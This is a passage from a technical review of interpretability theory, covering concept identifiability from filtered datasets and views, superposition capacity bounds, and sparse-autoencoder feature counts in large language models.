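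High linear similarity can be misleading because, with 1,000 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, a linear map can generally match any two representations perfectly, even random ones. For GPT-2, Roeder and colleagues used many more inputs than coordinates and kept only the directions along which the representations vary most (between 16 and 768 of them). Dropping the other directions reduces false matches due to noise, but it can also remove rare features. A property that appears in one text in a million contributes very little to the total variance, so two models could agree almost perfectly on this measure and still differ in most of their rare features. The evidence on individual sparse features is mixed. Some studies cited by Klindt and colleagues found similar features in different models, while another found that they often differ.

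Strong convergence between independently trained models would still support the first premise of the argument for full recovery, that there is a fact about what the factors are. Such agreement would be hard to explain if the models' features were arbitrary. But large language models have similar architectures and learn from much the same web text, so they could also agree on features that are convenient for prediction but are not variables in the process that produced the text.

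Convergence would not reveal the number of factors either. Suppose two models' representations have 1,000 coordinates each and are exact linear functions of each other. If one representation is a weighted sum of 1,000, 100,000 or ten million directions, so is the other, because a linear map turns every such sum into another with the same number of terms.

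## Recovering only a chosen set of concepts

A researcher who does not know how many factors underlie the data can still try to recover a few of them. Rajendran and colleagues think this is often the only realistic aim, because the true factors may be too numerous to learn and may not mean anything to people. The concepts people care about are fewer, and the list changes over time. For example, nobody needed a concept of mobile phones a century ago.

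### Concepts, valuations and filtered datasets

Rajendran and colleagues define a concept as a linear map A that turns the d coordinates of the hidden vector Z into one or more numbers. An image satisfies the concept with valuation b if AZ = b. An atomic concept, such as redness, is a single weighted sum ⟨a, Z⟩. "Small dark red object" combines two atomic concepts, so A has two rows, and b contains a low value for size and a high value for redness.

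The learner receives one unfiltered dataset and several that someone has filtered for particular valuations. People filter imprecisely, so the model assumes that they see ⟨a, Z⟩ plus some normally distributed noise and keep the images for which the result is b. If p(z) is the density before filtering, the density afterwards is proportional to

p(z) · exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Images whose redness is close to b are the most likely to survive, and nothing else about an image affects its chances. A filter for several atomic concepts multiplies p(z) by one such term for each.

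The concepts are identifiable if any two models that fit all the datasets agree on the value of every chosen concept for every image, up to order, scale and shift. The models may disagree about everything else in Z. Rajendran and colleagues proved that n atomic concepts are identifiable under four conditions.

1. The mixing function f is injective and differentiable.
2. The vectors a₁, …, aₙ are linearly independent, so no concept is a weighted sum of the others.
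3. Every filter has normal noise with the same σ.
4. The filters vary enough. For any two concepts, some dataset must filter for the first but not the second. A further condition on the valuations requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets.

The learner does not need to know which concepts each dataset was filtered for, because the proof works this out from the data.

### Why n + 2 datasets are enough

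The case of one concept shows why d drops out. Suppose one dataset contains objects filtered for redness b₁ and another contains objects filtered for redness b₂. As in the proof for iVAE, subtracting one log density from the other removes the effect of f. Here p(z) cancels too, which leaves

log p₁(x) − log p₂(x) = (b₁ − b₂)⟨a, z⟩/σ² + constant.

A learner can estimate the left side by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, which gives ⟨a, z⟩ up to scale and shift. The other coordinates of Z no longer appear in the equation, however many there are.

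With n concepts, comparing a filtered dataset with the unfiltered one gives a function of x that depends only on the n values ⟨aᵢ, z⟩ and their squares. The proof method behind iVAE would treat the values and squares as 2n separate unknowns and so need 2n + 1 datasets. Rajendran and colleagues use the fact that each value determines its own square, so they need only n + 2 datasets, of which n + 1 are filtered and one is unfiltered. They suspect that n + 1 in total would be enough, as in the example with one concept.

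For 10 concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, 12 datasets are therefore enough. In one suitable design, dataset 1 is filtered for concept 1, dataset 2 for concepts 1 and 2, dataset 3 for concepts 2 and 3, and so on up to dataset 10 for concepts 9 and 10. Dataset 11 is filtered for concept 10 alone, and dataset 12 is unfiltered. Each concept appears in two filters, which must use different valuations for it. Limiting each filter to at most two concepts helps because combining many would leave very few images. If ten independent filters each kept a tenth of the images, applying all ten would keep one image in ten billion.

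Full recovery with one intervention per factor would take about 1,000 datasets. If each intervention can hold hundreds of factors constant, the contrast is smaller. Full recovery would then take only 13 interventions and two baselines under the logarithmic result of Lee, Jin and Aragam, which applies only to linear mixing. Both figures count datasets rather than examples, and a classifier may need a great many images to learn that 990 dimensions are irrelevant.

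### Tests on simulated data and on TruthfulQA

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data by training a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. They gave the last layer the same form as the log ratio of the densities. With two concepts in a three-dimensional space and nonlinear mixing, the learned values explained 94% of the variance in the true ones, and the average correlation was 0.96. With four concepts in eight dimensions, the figures were 94% and 0.87. These results agree with the theorem, but the largest case had only eight dimensions, so the experiments provide little evidence about recovering ten concepts among a thousand.

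In the second experiment, Rajendran and colleagues tried to make the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA answer more truthfully. They built on Inference-Time Intervention, an existing technique that adds a fixed vector to some of the model's internal activations while it generates text. The vector is the average difference between the activations for true and false answers to the same questions. They explain that averaging should work because every pair differs in truth, while the other differences vary from pair to pair and should mostly cancel. They then replaced the plain average with a weighted one that favours training questions similar to the current question.

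On the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the unmodified model scored 25.7%. The plain average raised this to 28.8% and the weighted average to 29.5%, a further gain equivalent to about six questions. Both averages also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.41 with the plain average and to 2.61 with the weighted one.

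This experiment illustrates a use of the framework but does not test the theorem. It assumes that LLaMA encodes truth linearly, and it uses none of the filtered datasets that the theorem requires. The theorem also recovers the reading ⟨a, Z⟩, which is a probe, whereas steering needs an arrow to add. Many arrows change the reading by the same amount but affect the rest of Z differently. Truth may not be an atomic concept, since the developers of the original technique found that a second, perpendicular direction was still informative after they removed the best direction for truth from one part of the model.

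### Views of the same item

Other methods recover part of Z without a filter for any concept, by comparing views of the same item. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs consisting of an image x and an altered copy x̃, which might be cropped or recoloured. They divided the factors into content c, which the alteration never changes, and style s, which it may change. Training looks for an encoder g that minimises

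E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs are spread. If g depended on style, its outputs for x and x̃ would differ whenever the style changed, and the first term would penalise this. The second term stops the encoder from giving every image the same output, and rewards it for keeping all of the content.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the best encoder satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, a property they call block-identifiability. The output contains all the information about the block of content factors, but h may mix the factors within it. If the content consists of shape and size, for example, each output may depend on both. The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style. However, every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the encoder must have as many outputs as there are content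 factors.

In simulations with five content factors and five style factors, the outputs explained 98 to 100% of the variance in the content. They explained only 7% of the variance in the style when all the factors were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. The 80% is consistent with the theorem, because much of the style can then be predicted from the content. A successful probe for a property therefore cannot show that a representation encodes that property separately.

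Tests on rendered scenes showed how hard it is to choose the block. When the altered copies were small crops, the encoder captured the background's hue almost perfectly but identified the object's class, one of seven, no better than chance, presumably because many small crops miss the object. Adding colour distortion made the class perfectly predictable. But it also made the positions of the object (R² = 0.69) and the spotlight (R² = 0.93) predictable, although crops alone had removed them.

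Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allowed any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the factors. An X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood sample, for instance, each show part of a patient's condition. The researchers proved that for any group of views, one can recover the block of factors that all of them share. Their example has six factors and four views:

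| View | Factors it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, while views 1 and 3 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 4. The overlap of two recoverable blocks is also recoverable, so the block of factors 1, 2 and 3 can be recovered. All four views share factors 1 and 2. Subtracting these from the block of factors 1, 2 and 3 isolates factor 3, but the theory allows this only if factor 3 is independent of factors 1 and 2. Factors 1 and 2 can't be separated from each other by comparing views, because both appear in every view.

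On two image datasets, Yao and colleagues' method scored 0.42 and 0.30 on a disentanglement metric with a maximum of 1. An earlier method scored 0.11 and 0.09. The improvement is clear, but the factors were still far from separate.

### Names from a few labels

Factors recovered from views come without names. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, calculated how many labelled examples it takes to match named concepts to recovered factors. Their method predicts the labels for each concept from all d coordinates of a representation, with a penalty that discourages it from using more than one coordinate. It then matches each concept to the coordinate with the most weight. To estimate the weights to within an error E for all concepts, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

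64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

labelled examples. Here σ is the noise in the labels, p is the number of terms used to model each coordinate's effect, and c depends on how correlated the coordinates are. The number of factors appears only inside a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 factors to 1,000 multiplies the bound by about 1.8.

The guarantee assumes a representation that has already separated all d factors, so the method makes full recovery easier to use but does not remove the need for it. The guarantee also requires correlations between coordinates to be below 1/14 when p = 1, although the method worked with stronger correlations in experiments. On images of 3D objects, using a representation from iVAE, the linear version mismatched 24% of the factors with 20 labels and none with 100. But even with 10,000 labels, the matched coordinates explained only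 48% of the variance in the concepts on average, which a neural network raised to 74%.

### Comparing classes and pairs of texts

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, dropped the assumption that concepts are linear and used comparisons between classes instead. Suppose that pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". They proved that one can separate the concepts found only in sharks from those found in turtles, and vice versa. "Predator" and "sleek body" may remain mixed until another class has only one of them. The theorem requires the concepts to be independent within each class and the chosen model to have the fewest links between classes and concepts. Its main advantage is that it still applies to some concepts when others do not vary enough to be recovered.

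*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of comparison to language models. The method subtracts the model's representation of one text from its representation of another, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Whatever the two texts share cancels, leaving only the changes in attractiveness, colour and texture. An autoencoder then rebuilds many such differences from as few directions as possible.

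If the model encodes concepts linearly, this recovers a direction for each concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale. As with the filters of Rajendran and colleagues, for any two of these concepts, one must sometimes change while the other stays the same. There can be any number of concepts that never vary within a pair, but those that do vary cannot outnumber the coordinates of the representation, which is a serious restriction. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing prompts at random in practice, but random texts differ in so many ways that they would probably violate this restriction.

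The researchers tested the method on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In an artificial dataset with two correlated concepts, the directions it found had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.58 for a published set of sparse autoencoders and 0.77 for linear probes. On four more realistic datasets, covering truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and gender in biographies, it scored between 0.62 and 0.82, higher than the sparse autoencoders on each, though only slightly on refusal. Linear probes scored highest on all four, between 0.78 and 1.00, so a probe still seems the better choice when labels for a concept are available.

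### Objections

Filters share the main limitation of linear probes, which is that someone must think of the concept first. Comparisons relax this requirement, because a researcher can recover a direction first and name it afterwards. But the choice of views, classes or pairs still determines what can be found. If no pair of texts differs in how deceptive it is, the method of Joshi and colleagues cannot find a direction for deception. However, under the n + 2 rule, each additional concept requires only about one more dataset, regardless of how many other factors there are.

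Another objection is that a dataset may select for a property correlated with the chosen concept. For example, Fokkema and colleagues note that a model trained on photographs from Switzerland may learn to associate cows with mountains. In the framework of Rajendran and colleagues, such a correlation is harmless in principle because it is part of p(z), which cancels. An ideal learner would therefore learn that a mountain makes no difference to whether a photograph passes the filter for cows. Learning this requires enough photographs of mountains without cows and of cows away from mountains.

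The problem is worse if the filter selects for the wrong property. Suppose annotators are asked to pick out true answers but tend to pick confident ones. The theorem then identifies the criterion they actually applied, which is partly confidence. More data from the same annotators would not reveal the mistake, but data from a second group with different habits might.

Partial recovery also leaves everything outside the span of the chosen concepts unknown, which is 990 of the 1,000 dimensions in the example above. Rajendran and colleagues accept this because no dataset selects for anything in those dimensions, and they argue that most practical tasks do not need them. One alternative is to give the unnamed part its own component of the representation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose representation is the sum of contributions from known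 concepts and from a much larger number of unknown ones, plus a remainder. Labels on chunks of text train the known part.

The assumption of linear encoding is less restrictive for raw data than it appears, because f can be almost any function, so we can usually choose the coordinates of Z so that redness is one of them. The stronger assumption is that, in those coordinates, the filter's noise is normal and has the same spread at every level of redness. A trained language model is different because its coordinates are already fixed, and a concept may be a curved function of them. The circle of weekdays, for instance, would need a concept with at least two dimensions.

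Linearity in language models has some theoretical support. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concept Component Analysis* that the last-layer representation of an ideal next-token predictor is approximately a weighted sum of the values log p(zᵢ | x), where zᵢ is a single concept and x is the text. Twenty yes-or-no concepts then contribute 40 numbers, whereas in the 2025 theorem by Liu, Gong and colleagues they contribute about a million, one for each combination. The conditions are similar to those of the earlier theorem, and the model linearly encodes the logarithm of a concept's probability rather than the concept's strength. To recover the individual values, Liu, Gao and colleagues still have to assume, as in sparse coding, that only a few concepts are active in any one text.

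## How many features a layer of a network can hold

Listing every feature in a layer is practical only if there are few enough of them. If every feature needed its own coordinate, a layer with 4,096 coordinates could hold at most 4,096 features, and a small team could work through the list. Superposition removes that limit by letting the directions that represent different features overlap, although each feature then interferes slightly with reading others. The number of features a layer can hold then depends mainly on how many are active at once and how the next layer reads them.

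### Two features in one coordinate

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example. Let f₁ and f₂ be two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has a single coordinate, h = f₁ − f₂, so it represents the two features in opposite directions.

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The next layer can therefore read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and both seem to be absent. This happens with probability p², which is also the mean squared error of each reading. Since each feature has variance p(1 − p), the share of the variance that a reading explains is

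R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

If each feature is active 1% of the time, R² is about 0.99.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by one constant and add another, so its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ and h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2. Making the features rarer does not raise this limit, because f₂ disturbs the linear estimate of f₁ every time it appears. A mediocre score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing from a layer.

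The network could instead use the coordinate only for f₁ and always report that f₂ is absent. The total squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for the shared coordinate with the ReLU. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

### What small networks learn

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether training would produce such arrangements. Each network compressed a list of features x into a few coordinates, h = Wx, and then estimated the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Every feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

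With five features and two coordinates, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had coordinates.

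Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes. If only one feature is active, a negative overlap with another feature causes no error, because the ReLU sets the negative value to 0. A negative bias b can remove small positive overlaps in the same way. Interference therefore matters mostly when several features are active together, which happens less often as features get rarer. The switch from dropping a feature to sharing a coordinate is abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

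When features share dimensions, some combinations are always impossible to tell apart. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features represented by arrows in a plane, at 120° to one another. A ReLU recovers any one feature exactly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, their arrows sum to zero and the layer is in the same state as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

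*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proved how much superposition can help in a similar network that uses an odd power such as t³ in place of the ReLU. It measured the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting zero. For a network with d coordinates and features that are active with probability p, the reduction is at most of order pd without superposition. With superposition and the cubic function, it reaches order pd³ if p is below about 1/d³, as if the network had d³ coordinates. For more common features, the reduction cannot exceed order d, provided that the strengths of active features have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Recovering m features almost perfectly, and outputting zero for the rest, would reduce the error roughly in proportion to pm, the average number of those features active at once.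 The limit of order d therefore restricts this average but not the total number of features.

### Recovery by search and by linear probes

For larger layers, let d be the number of coordinates, m the number of features, and k the largest number of features active on any one input. The representation is h = Az, where z lists the strengths of the m features and each column of A is the arrow for one feature. Logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise.

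Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums. Two inputs z and z′ give the same h only if A(z − z′) = 0. Since each input has at most k active features, z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If d is at least of order k log(m/k), a random matrix A approximately preserves the length of every such difference, so different inputs give different h. The quantity k log(m/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features from m. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved in the 2000s that a program can recover z exactly by finding, among all the lists that would produce h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths.

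A layer of a neural network cannot run such a search in one step, since each of its units only takes a weighted sum and applies a simple function. Garg and colleagues asked how many coordinates are needed if a fixed linear probe has to read each feature. They required every reading to be within ε of the feature's true strength, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that order k² log m coordinates are enough and that at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The number of coordinates needed therefore grows almost with the square of k, whereas in compressed sensing it grows roughly in proportion to k.

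The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses each feature's arrow as its own probe. If all the arrows have length 1 and no two overlap (have a dot product) by more than μ = ε/k in absolute value, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most k · ε/k = ε. If a coin toss sets each coordinate of every arrow to 1/√d or −1/√d, the probability that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). This is below 1 when m is less than exp(dμ²/4), so a suitable set of m arrows must exist.

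The proof that many fewer dimensions would not be enough must allow for probes that differ from the arrows. It uses an m × m table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of probe i and arrow j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with r rows, ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, any r features must therefore include a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k.

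Garg and colleagues then treat every such pair as an edge in a graph. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which any r points include two joined by an edge must have many edges. If r is about m/4k, there are enough edges that at least 2k features disturb the same probe. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates only k of these shifts the reading by more than ε. The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features when the probe has a bias and a ReLU, which are usual parts of a single network layer.

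If probes can differ from arrows, counting the arrows that are nearly perpendicular does not give the number of features. Garg and colleagues constructed a layer in which all the arrows point in almost the same direction, as do all the probes, yet every reading is accurate.

### Estimates for 4,096 coordinates

With μ = ε/k, the construction with random arrows guarantees room for about

m ≈ exp(dε²/4k²)

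features. Take d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, which is just enough to tell 0 from 1. The guarantee covers about 2 trillion features for k = 3, 28,000 for k = 5 and 13 for k = 10.

The formula describes what one simple construction is certain to achieve in the worst case. It is not a ceiling, as the last figure shows, because 4,096 perpendicular arrows would hold 4,096 features for any k. Carefully designed arrows can also do better than random ones. For example, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner used finite-field theory to construct d³ arrows whose overlaps are at most a constant times 1/√d. But with many more than 4,096 arrows, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/64 however they are arranged, so any guarantee based only on small overlaps fails above about k = 32.

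The worst case may also be too strict, because it requires accurate readings even if the k active features are the ones that interfere most with a particular probe. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies random arrows when the active set is also random. Each overlap has a typical size of 1/√d, but about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. With a million features, 20 of them active, and 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.07. The largest disturbance among the million inactive features is about five times as big, so their readings stay below about 0.37. The readings of the 20 active features stay above about 0.83, so a threshold of 0.6 separates the two groups.

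Li and colleagues proved that this method works for nearly all random sets of active yes-or-no features once d exceeds roughly

k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log m))².

For 4,096 coordinates, the formula allows about 300 million features if 50 are active at once, and about 10³⁰ if 20 are. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of large k.

The next table gives the number of coordinates for a million features with 20 of them active, calculated from formulas by Garg and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. The last row uses a compressed sensing result that Li and colleagues cite.

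| How the features are read | Inputs that must work | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate for each feature | all | 1,000,000 |
| Linear probes, random arrows, ε = 0.5 | every set of 20 | 88,000 are enough |
| Thresholds, random arrows | nearly all random sets of 20 | about 1,200 |
| Search for the smallest total strength, random arrows | typical sets of 20, positive strengths | about 430 |

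Real text falls between the random case and the worst case. Its features occur together in regular patterns, so the set of active features is not random, but nobody chooses that set to confuse a probe. Training could also adapt to these patterns by keeping the arrows far apart for features that often occur together.

Networks don't necessarily learn as many features as a layer can hold. When Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 equally important features into 30 coordinates, doubling the number of coordinates only doubled the number of features learned, although the bounds would allow exponential growth.

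### Numerical precision

None of these bounds gives an absolute maximum. With unlimited precision, a few coordinates could hold any number of features. Li and colleagues describe a code that numbers the features and stores the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the numbers of the active ones. If features 3 and 7 are active, the polynomial is

(y − 3)²(y − 7)² = y⁴ − 20y³ + 142y² − 420y + 441,

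and the layer stores −20, 142, −420 and 441. Four coordinates are enough for any two active features, however long the list is. But for features numbered close to a million, the last coefficient is close to 10²⁴, and the network would have to store it very accurately.

Real networks store each coordinate with a fixed number of bits. Shi and colleagues give the general limit. If each of d coordinates lies between −R and R, and the next layer can distinguish only values at least δ apart, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable representations. With 16 bits per coordinate, 4,096 coordinates have at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible settings. There are at least (m/20)²⁰ ways to choose 20 active features from m. If every choice can occur and needs its own setting, m must be below 10⁹⁸⁸. If some combinations never occur, the maximum is higher but still finite, since a finite number of settings can encode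 only finitely many yes-or-no properties.

This proves that the list ends, but a limit of 10⁹⁸⁸ is useless to anyone who hopes to read it.

### Storing features and computing them

Earlier layers have to compute a layer's features with a limited number of weights, which sets a much lower limit on how many features the layer can hold. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute m new features from yes-or-no inputs. Each new feature is the AND of two inputs, so it is active only when both are. A task is an ordered list of m pairs of inputs, and one architecture must be able to perform every task when given the right weights.

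The lower bound comes from counting. Two different tasks need different weights, since otherwise the network would give the same answers to both. A fixed set of m pairs can be listed in m! orders, each a different task, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is of order m log m. A fixed number of d × d weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, contains only order d² bits, so m is at most of order d²/log d. Adler and Shavit prove a bound of the same order for networks that make mistakes on a fixed share of the inputs, if that share is less than half.

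Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach this limit, using about √m log m neurons. In the simplest case, each output has its own small random set of neurons, which they call a channel. The weights send an output's two inputs to its channel, where each neuron adds them and subtracts 1. The result is positive only if both inputs are active, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Channels share neurons, so they interfere slightly, but averaging over a channel and applying a threshold removes the interference. With Dan Alistarh, they later found similar channels in small networks trained in the usual way.

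Storage capacity can grow exponentially with d, but this limit on computation grows more slowly than d². A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16-bit weights contains 268 million bits, enough to specify the order of about 12 million outputs. By the same calculation, a whole model with seven billion 16-bit parameters could compute at most about 3.7 billion features if someone else chose and ordered them in advance.

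It is uncertain how far these figures apply to a language model. The bound concerns an architecture that must handle every task in the family, and one particular task can require a much smaller network. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues in which a single layer computes the AND of every possible pair of inputs. Its width grows only as a power of log m, because the task is always the same and the weights need not specify which pairs to compute. The result is mainly theoretical, since that power of the logarithm is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The requirement of a fixed order may also be too strict, because later layers in a real network can adapt to whatever order training produces. Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound without this requirement, under which the same weights might specify many more features.

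It is less clear whether ordinary training makes networks compute in superposition than whether it makes them store features that way. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over a network with 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network did better than it would have by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task also contained an accidental linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a similar network without the mixture and found that it handled half the features and ignored the rest. But when they penalised the fourth power of the errors instead of the square, which gives large errors more weight, the network spread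 each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used every neuron for 10 to 12 features. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the objective.

The difference between storing and computing also affects which properties should be listed as features. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable random layer, without training, lets a linear probe read the AND of every pair of its inputs. A layer may thus contain a huge number of readable properties that the rest of the network never uses. The next layer cannot use them all separately, since a layer with 4,096 neurons computes only 4,096 weighted sums. Explaining what a model does requires only the properties that affect its later computations. The number of parameters is probably a better guide to how many of these there are than the number of coordinates.

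These bounds therefore give only limited support to the second premise of the argument for full recovery, that there are few enough features to list. The number is finite in any real network, but the limits on storage do not make it small, and even the stricter limit on computation allows millions in a single layer. Checking 12 million features at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take one person about 68 years without a day off. Measurement is needed to show whether real models come anywhere near such numbers.

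## Counting the features found in trained language models

A trained layer may hold far fewer features than the theoretical limits allow, so researchers have tried to extract and count the features of real models. Their main tool, the sparse autoencoder, has produced lists with tens of millions of entries. These lists are hard to turn into a count because they can omit rare features and contain many entries for a single feature.

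### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse coding needs a separate search for every input, which a sparse autoencoder replaces with one network layer. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes a strength for each dictionary element i,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where x is the representation, and the vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ are learned in training. A decoder then rebuilds the representation as

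x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of element i and c is a constant vector. Each element therefore has both a probe, eᵢ, and an arrow, dᵢ. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The second term is a penalty that keeps few elements active, as in sparse coding. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the network could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every arrow, which leaves x̂ unchanged.

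The penalty also makes the strengths too low. Suppose one arrow of length 1 is enough to rebuild x, and its true strength is 3. The loss at strength f is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by dropping the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero, so the training loss is just ‖x − x̂‖².

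In both versions, the researchers choose the number of elements before training, so a dictionary's size is not in itself a count of features.

### Dictionaries with millions of elements

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 elements on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A month later, Gao and colleagues released results for a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

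Many of the elements turned out to be dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Elements | Dead | Live elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, small | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, large | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

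The largest dictionary thus had fewer live elements than one half its size. Gao and colleagues kept most of their elements alive by starting training with each element's probe equal to its arrow, and by adding a loss term that makes dead elements help rebuild what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of the elements died in some of their tests.

The definition of "dead" can also misclassify elements that detect rare features. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, so an element that detected it perfectly would usually count as dead.

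Even the live elements fail to capture a lot of what is in the representations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the representations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's representations with reconstructions, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

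Later dictionaries have not all been larger. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a related method with 30 million elements, but these covered all the model's layers. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (*The Geometric Wall*, 2026) analysed 844 published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. The largest of these dictionaries has about a million elements. Larger language models probably need larger dictionaries, since Gao and colleagues found that the number of elements required for a given accuracy rises with model size.

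### London boroughs and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by searching them for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet had clearly learned. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt ending with the concept's name and noted the five most active elements on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each element from text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding element in the largest dictionary.

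The researchers took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. This is plausible, but the test can't prove it. As they point out, a model could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so some boroughs may have no feature of their own. The model's weights could also store a fact about a borough that never appears as a separate direction in the middle layer.

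The results were more systematic when Templeton and colleagues tested concepts of different frequencies, taking 100 to 200 from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. The dictionaries usually had an element for common concepts but not for rare ones. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding an element passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live elements. For the dictionary with 12 million live elements, this is roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live elements.

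This rule has two possible explanations. The model may have features for rare concepts that appeared too rarely in the autoencoder's training text for the autoencoder to learn them. Or these concepts may have appeared too rarely in the model's own training text for the model to develop features for them, in which case the dictionary is not missing anything. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because the autoencoders and the model learned from similar text.

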